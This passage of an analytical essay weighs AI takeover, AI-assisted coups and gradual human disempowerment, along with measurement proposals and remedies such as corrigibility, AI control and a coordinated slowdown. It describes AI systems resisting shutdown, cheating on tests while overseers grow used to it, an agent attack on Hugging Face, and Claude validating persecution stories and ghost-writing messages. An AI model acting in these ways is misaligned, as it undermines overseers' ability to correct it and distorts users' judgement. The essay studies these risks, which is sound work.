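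The political scientist Barbara Harff tested this kind of approach statistically in 2003. She examined 126 civil wars and collapses of government that began between 1955 and 1997, of which 35 led to genocide or politically motivated mass murder. Her model used six factors, including autocratic government, earlier genocides and an ideology that excluded some groups, and classified about three-quarters of the cases correctly. A forecaster who always predicted "no genocide" would have been right in 72% of the cases but would have missed all 35 mass killings, so Harff's model was still far more useful.

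The Early Warning Project, run by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, regularly forecasts the risk of new mass killings in more than 160 countries. In tests on past years, about two in three new mass killings began in countries that its model would have ranked among the 30 at greatest risk. A random choice of 30 countries would have included fewer than one in five. But mass killings are rare, so most countries on the list will not have one. If three began over two years, two of them in listed countries, the other 28 would have had none. A high ranking is a reason to look more closely at a country, but a poor basis for predicting that killing will start there.

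AI researchers could similarly track whether a takeover or coup was becoming possible, without waiting for proof that anyone wanted one. They would have much less data, since Harff had 35 cases to learn from and an AI takeover has never happened. They can list plausible risk factors but can't yet check which ones predict a takeover.

### How to measure human influence

With gradual disempowerment, we can track only the conditions, at least until someone tries to make people's loss of influence permanent. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes measures for each of the three areas where Kulveit and colleagues expect that loss.

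| Area | Proposed measures | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP; AI's share, counted separately from labour and capital; the fraction of major company decisions that AI mainly makes; unsupervised spending by AI | Companies rarely record whether a person or a program really made a decision |
| Culture | The proportion of popular content that people mainly create; how common and how deep relationships with AI are; how well AI persuades people or invents ideologies | Much content is partly human and partly AI |
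| Politics | The complexity of laws; the role of AI in courts, policy and security forces; how well democratic procedures still influence outcomes | Laws were becoming more complicated long before AI |

Kulveit and colleagues also want researchers to track how these areas affect one another, for example by studying how much AI systems take part in lobbying and financial regulation. They warn that GDP growth could hide a loss of human influence.

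Measures of decisions match the theory more closely than measures of income do. A retired shareholder may have a large income and no idea what her companies do, while a poorly paid inspector can close a factory. But statisticians have measured incomes for generations and have hardly begun to count automated decisions, so most of the available evidence is indirect.

The proposal also lacks thresholds. Kulveit and colleagues list the point beyond which human influence would be "critically compromised" as an open question. Without an answer, a government could publish all of these figures every year and never reach a level that required it to act.

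### Workers' share of income

The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the US labour share, the part of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits, at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Commerce Department's measure, which compares pay and benefits with all the income earned in the country, was 49.6%. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

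The theory predicts this direction, but much of the fall came too early for AI to explain. The labour share was 63.9% at the start of 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. The index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) implies an average of about 56.5% for 2017. Roughly two-thirds of the fall since 2000 had therefore happened by 2017, five years before the release of ChatGPT. The fall is also hard to reconcile with the claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* that labour's share had stayed at around 60% for over a century, although that figure comes from different data.

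The index fell by 1.6% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, about twice the average yearly fall since 2000. But one year is a short period, and the Bureau revises its estimates. Its first estimate for the second quarter was 52.8%, lower than the figure for the third.

Economists have other explanations for the recent decline. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) points out that employers briefly struggled to find staff during the pandemic and that workers' bargaining position has worsened markedly since. Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, explains that the share falls whenever productivity, prices or both grow faster than wages. A burst of inflation could therefore lower the share even if automation replaced no workers.

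Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income*, objects that wages and salaries are only part of national income. The objection is fair as a point about living standards, since many households also receive pensions, dividends and government payments. It is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, who expect people to live partly on such income while losing the influence they had because they were needed.

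The theory would be less plausible if the labour share stopped falling while AI took over a large part of the work, or if the share had fallen just as fast in industries that hardly use AI. A fall mainly in the industries that automated most would support the first part of the theory, about income. Researchers would still have to show that governments and companies had become less responsive to the people who lost out.

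### Counting the users of AI

A survey can easily count the firms and workers that use AI, but that count is a poor measure of control. A florist who asks a chatbot to improve an advertisement counts as a user, and so does an insurer that lets AI refuse claims without review. Use may also rise because the tools are cheaper or because employers tell staff to try them. Even if every firm used AI, the theory would be wrong about them if their employees still made the important decisions and could overrule the system without much difficulty or penalty. A more useful survey would measure how often people reject an AI system's recommendation and what happens to them when they do.

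### Disempowering conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about individuals from 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Anthropic's Claude. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic when they wrote it, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make inauthentic value judgements, or act against their own values.

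Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince her that the forest is scrubland, or pressure her into putting economic needs above her concern for nature. Or she might be short of time and ask it to write her public comment, which then fails to express her view.

The researchers used Clio, an analysis tool that protects users' privacy, to rate each conversation for its potential to do any of these things. They could seldom observe the harm itself, because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or does afterwards. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort a user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user. The problems were most common in conversations about personal matters, such as relationships and health.

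In some of the worst conversations, Claude confirmed users' elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages and told users when to send them, and users apparently sent them word for word. Some later regretted it, and the study quotes the phrase "it wasn't me".

Even a rate below one in a thousand can affect many people. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day and one in 2,000 had this potential, that would be 50,000 conversations a day.

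Moderate or severe cases also became more common in conversations where users left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase was clearest after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues don't know the cause. Different people may have started leaving feedback, or users may have grown to trust AI more and so told it more about their private lives.

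Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. If people like an exchange that distorts their judgement, they won't complain about it, and a company that trains its models on users' approval may get more such exchanges. The ratings are good evidence that people can welcome a loss of influence as it happens. A milder explanation is that people in distress are grateful for any help and rate it highly.

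The study measures something narrower than gradual disempowerment. Its definition excludes losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars, if the person can still understand the world and act on their values. Someone who let a perfectly faithful AI system run her whole life might not count as disempowered. If everyone did the same, the study's rates could fall to zero while institutions stopped needing people. Falling rates would be evidence of less manipulation and would weaken the suggestion that assistants become more disempowering as they spread, but they would not affect the argument about the economy and the state.

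### How NASA got used to damaged seals

Even a clear measurement may fail as a warning if people get used to it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied an example in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that two rubber rings should have sealed.

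Vaughan expected to find that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. She found instead that they had mostly followed the rules, and that their idea of an acceptable risk had changed:

1. The designers assumed that hot gas would never reach the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had eroded one of them.
2. They ran tests, which suggested that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal the joint. They judged the damage acceptable, and the shuttle went on flying.
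3. Damage appeared on later flights too. Because engineers had already accepted some erosion, they compared each new case with the previous ones rather than with the original design, in which there should have been none.
4. In 1985 gas burned right through a first ring and damaged the second. The engineers analysed this as well and found reasons to continue.

Vaughan called this process the "normalisation of deviance". Engineers discussed the damage in formal reviews before the flights, and nobody concealed it. Each decision seemed reasonable given the one before.

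The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged them, and the company's managers withdrew the advice. In the discussion, people compared only the flights on which the rings had been damaged, and saw no clear link with temperature because damage had occurred on both cool and warm days. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also included the flights without damage. It found damage on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F (19°C) or above.

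Organisations could drift in the same way when they hand decisions to AI. Suppose a bank's staff check every loan decision its AI system makes. They find few errors, so the next year they check half, and the year after that a quarter. Each cut looks modest compared with the previous year's level. After five cuts they check about 3%, a level the managers would probably have rejected at the start.

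People can also get used to warning signs of a takeover. If a company releases a model that cheats in 4% of tests and nothing terrible happens, 4% may become the accepted rate for the next model. This would help a system that was hiding something, because its overseers would have learned to ignore the small signs.

Vaughan's idea is easier to apply after a disaster than before one. The shuttle was an experimental craft with many faults, and most of the faults engineers accepted never killed anyone. Grounding it for each one would have meant never flying. But the pattern Vaughan described also preceded a later accident. By 2003, NASA managers had seen foam break off the shuttle's fuel tank and strike the craft on many flights, and had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. That January, a piece of foam made a hole in the wing of *Columbia*, and the shuttle broke up on its way home,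 killing another seven people.

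## What would prevent each kind of catastrophe?

After the *Columbia* disaster, NASA grounded the shuttle for more than two years. Nobody could halt AI use that way if the danger came from thousands of firms and ministries, each adopting AI for sensible reasons. Chin therefore matches preventive measures to kinds of risk. For intended harm, these include identifying a company's customers, disrupting malicious use and protecting models from theft. For unintended harm, they include holding people accountable and investigating past failures. For harm that arises among many agents, Chin suggests mapping how they interact.

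This sorting is useful, but a remedy for one catastrophe can also make another more likely.

### Remedies against an AI that wants control

Developers can try to give a system harmless aims, test it before release and keep the ability to switch it off. The off switch matters most if the first two measures fail, but a system with a goal has a reason to resist being switched off.

*Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares and three colleagues, examines rewarding an AI system for shutting down to make up for the reward it loses by not finishing its task. If the system gets 100 points for finishing and 100 for shutting down, it gains nothing by resisting. The two rewards must match, because if shutting down earned 110 points, the system would do better to provoke people into pressing the off switch. A system that is indifferent to shutdown also has no incentive to keep its off switch working, and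 might build a successor without one.

Testing protects people only if a bad result stops the release. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the US government to require tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. That concern is a reason to let someone other than the leading companies write the tests, but not to reject them.

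Testing a finished model may also come too late. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with employee-like access, to examine training and report incidents, much as bank regulators sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. He was responding partly to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet. Anthropic immediately committed to having such evaluators. In *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match the commitment.

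### Dividing authority among people

None of this stops people who want to use an obedient AI to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup, that governments buy these systems from several suppliers, and that auditors check models for secret loyalties.

Suppose five officials control an army's AI, and each has a one in ten chance of being willing to join a coup. If any of them can give orders alone, there is a 41% chance that at least one is willing. If every order needs three signatures, the chance that at least three are willing is about 0.9%. But this assumes that the officials decide independently. If a president chose all five for their personal loyalty, requiring three signatures may be little safer than requiring one.

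The rule also has to cover training, since anyone who can retrain the system can remove the signature requirement. It should probably also be easier to stop the system than to use it, for example by requiring only one official to halt it but three to use it. However, a plotter with the power to halt it could stop the forces defending the government.

### When obedience is the problem

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that reducing the risk of misalignment can increase the risk of misuse. If AI that outperforms people at practically all intellectual work is misaligned, it may take power from humanity. If it instead does what its designers or users want, it may give that power to whoever commands it.

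They think the size of this trade-off depends on the circumstances, and that some approaches to alignment could in principle avoid it. But they argue that many current techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Besides good governance, they recommend making models more robust and using "AI control", which means restricting what a system can do in case its aims turn out to be harmful. For instance, a developer might have a second model check every action before it takes effect. Such restrictions could also hinder a human plotter who can't switch them off.

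Developers could also train AI to refuse unlawful orders. This would make a coup harder, but the AI would sometimes have to overrule people. If it mistook a lawful shutdown for part of a coup, it might resist the shutdown.

Plans to end the race between AI developers face the same conflict. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a country that races to build superintelligence could lose to its rival, provoke a war or lose control of the technology. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a national programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. A single project could end the competition between American companies and give its engineers more time for safety. But it would also put the most powerful AI under the control of a few officials, with no rival company to expose or resist them. It might also make China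 speed up, although Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

### Protecting people's influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* sorts its remedies into four groups. The first is measurement. The second limits AI's influence, for example by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, or taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation in important sectors. A law might allow only human judges to decide child custody.

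Kulveit and his co-authors expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because they mean giving up some of AI's benefits. The greater the lost benefits, the more people gain by getting round a limit. For example, an overworked judge might sign whatever the system drafts. Countries would also have to adopt the limits together, or the strongest economies could be the ones whose people had the least influence.

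Davidson's more basic objection is that if AI were reliably aligned and made better decisions than people, keeping people in charge could be a grave mistake, rather like letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. This is a good argument for taking AI's advice, and perhaps for letting it decide many things, but a weaker one for giving up the power to take those decisions back, since people may discover later that they trusted the system too much.

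Redistribution would protect people's incomes, but yearly payments would leave them dependent on the state. Davidson suggests using taxes on AI to give everyone capital instead. The law would require people to invest it and let them spend only the returns. At a 4% annual return after inflation, $500,000 would provide $20,000 a year without a new vote in parliament. Anthropic has proposed capital accounts too, along with wage insurance. A later government could still confiscate the capital, but taking property from every citizen would probably be harder than cutting a benefit.

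The third group of measures strengthens people's influence directly. It includes faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI whose work people can understand, and AI delegates that represent a person's interests in dealings too quick for people to follow. More democracy would not be enough by itself, because if AI distorted what voters believed, a government that followed every vote would act on those distorted beliefs. A government could regulate AI-made culture to prevent this, but it would then have more control over what its voters think.

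The fourth group is research into how whole societies of people and AI systems could keep serving human interests. This research is the least developed, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Engineers working to prevent an AI takeover also have many unsolved problems, but they have a clearer idea of what they are trying to build.

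### Measures that help against all three

Keeping essential services able to run without AI would probably help prevent the widest range of catastrophes. A power company might operate its grid by hand for a few days each year, much as airline pilots practise landing without the autopilot. People could then shut down a dangerous AI system without also cutting off electricity and food. Plotters would still depend on skilled people who might refuse to help them, and those people would keep some of their bargaining power. However, companies would have to pay to maintain skills they hardly use, which competition discourages.

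| Measure | Effect on an AI takeover | Effect on an AI-assisted coup | Effect on gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that obeys its operator | Makes it less likely | Makes it easier | Protects operators more than other people |
| One national AI project | Allows more time for safety, unless foreign rivals speed up | Makes it easier | Reduces competition at home but leaves fewer people in control |
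| Regular payments from the state | Little | Leaves people dependent on whoever controls the state | Protects incomes better than influence |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | Can find harmful aims | Can find secret loyalties, if they report to outsiders | Make an agreement to slow down easier to check |
| Services that can run without AI | Make shutdown affordable | Preserve people whose refusal matters | Preserve skills and bargaining power |

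Slowing AI development could also help in all three cases by giving researchers, voters and legislators more time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation to limit how fast AI can improve itself and set a pace for the most advanced models. He rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable. But a slowdown might make a coup easier if the leading companies used it to keep newcomers out.

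### Why companies that want to slow down might not

Competition can push a company to drop human review even if the company would like everyone to keep it. Agreements can also fail even when no company wants to cheat, because a little distrust can be enough to make them race. Suppose five AI companies would each gain 10 if all of them slowed down. A company that races gets 6, whatever the others do, and one that slows down while any other races gets nothing. If a company is 95% sure that each of its four rivals will slow down, there is an 81% chance that all four will. Slowing down is then worth 8.1 on average, so the company slows down. If it is only 85% sure of each rival, the chance falls to 52% and the average value to 5.2, so it races.

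Inspection could reduce the distrust, which is one reason for having evaluators inside companies. Inspection is harder between countries. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is difficult to count. Davidson notes that one country could ask its AI to inspect another country's AI, but the second country would have to open its training data and code to a system it has no reason to trust.

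In the United States, competition law is another obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn an agreement to limit output without considering its purpose. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts could treat a joint pause this way, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell products. A company that pauses alone does not break this rule, but it achieves little. Commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a joint pause work, but would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

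Safety may not be a sufficient defence against an antitrust claim. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might treat catastrophic risks from AI more sympathetically, but a company's lawyers could not count on it.

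On 12 September 2026 Amodei published his call for a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported it the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make the subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The complaint relies on the companies' own public statements, as Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

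In the lawsuit described in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs accept that each company may decide to slow down alone, and that all of them may ask for regulation. They object to what they call a "shortcut" by which companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs use it as evidence that coordination was under way, but it is also evidence that individual accountability may not be enough.

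Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies need not wait for an exemption or a law before they begin. Both could be right, because they may have different steps in mind. A company can on its own admit evaluators or delay a model, but agreeing with rivals on how fast everyone may develop AI is much riskier legally.

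Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for a waiver a ruse. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection. One answer they could choose was that existing antitrust principles are enough without an exemption. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that AI companies already have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. That seems reasonable for exchanging safety research, but less convincing for a joint limit on development, which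 a court might condemn whatever its purpose. Felstead thinks new guidance from federal agencies would help, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

The government has so far relied mainly on voluntary promises. In late September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

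Felstead prefers a law that requires every leading developer to stop when a model reaches a specified level of danger. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. The law would also give each company more reason to trust that its rivals will stop. This fits Young's view that the parties with the most power over a structure should do the most to change it. But the law would bind only companies under one country's jurisdiction, and Felstead doesn't expect Congress to pass it soon.

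### Can the law recognise cumulative harm?

Existing AI laws are better suited to sudden disasters. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. As enacted, it defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that "a single incident" will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve an AI model acting in certain ways, such as giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

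An AI model that stole $2 billion in one unsupervised attack would therefore meet the definition. If it instead committed 20,000 unrelated thefts of $100,000 each, the total would be the same, but no single incident would come close to the threshold. Gradual disempowerment would be even further outside the definition, because it might involve no theft, attack or escape. Much of an AI-assisted coup could also fall outside it, since users would control the AI and people would supervise its crimes.

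The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, names four systemic risks, which Chin lists as follows: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. "Loss of control" means that people can't reliably direct, change or shut down a model. This definition might not cover a ministry that could switch off its AI but no longer knew how to govern without it.

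The code is more flexible than SB 53, however, because it also calls for companies to look for other risks to society as a whole. The listed traits to consider include whether harm compounds and whether it is difficult or impossible to reverse, which both fit gradual disempowerment well. High speed is also listed, and fits it badly. A bigger problem is that each company assesses its own models, while gradual disempowerment would come from what many companies and their customers do together.

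Laws can deal with this kind of harm. Under the US Clean Water Act, states must calculate how much of a pollutant an overloaded river can take and divide that total among its sources. Such a rule could have saved the people downstream of the twenty factories. But a river's total is based on measurable facts about health and water, while nobody yet knows how many decisions a society can hand to AI before it can't take them back. Legislators would have to set a limit for AI with much less evidence.

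### Can gradual problems wait?

Davidson argues that most work on gradual disempowerment can wait. By the time a takeover or coup becomes obvious, it may be too late to stop, and a powerful opponent will be resisting. People have time to study a gradual problem as it develops, and they could use much better AI to solve it. If everyone were losing out, they would all have a strong reason to act. Early rules might do harm by protecting the wrong jobs or blocking useful systems.

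As people lose influence, they may also lose the means to respond. A union whose members do 60% of the work in a port can close it with a strike. If they do only 5% of the work ten years later, they may understand the problem better but can no longer close the port. The same could happen to journalists, civil servants and voters. Better AI would help only if it were faithful and if the people losing influence could use it.

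How much time they would have depends partly on how fast AI improves. Felstead cites a finding by METR that the length of the software tasks AI can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, which would make it eight times as long after a year. Amodei wrote in September that progress had become drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts estimated an even chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated timelines have shortened quickly in recent years, and many people now expect AI that matches the best humans at most mental work within a decade.

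If progress continues at this speed, a gradual catastrophe may take less than forty years. If people handed over 30% of their remaining decisions each year instead of 10%, their share would fall below half in the second year rather than the seventh. By comparison, the EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law.

Any date is uncertain, because estimates that have moved so quickly could move again. The estimates also concern what AI will be able to do, not how quickly courts, hospitals and armies will hand decisions to it. Rendall and colleagues mention sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production. But an institution that buys AI as a service may be able to adopt a better model within days.

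Davidson's advice therefore suits some measures better than others. Parliaments can wait to set the rate of a tax on AI or the size of a citizen's capital account, because they can adjust both later. They have less reason to delay rights of appeal to a human official, inspections of AI companies or divided control over military AI, because people who benefit from the absence of these rules will be harder to overrule once they have more power. Preserving manual skills can't wait either, because the people who could teach them will retire.
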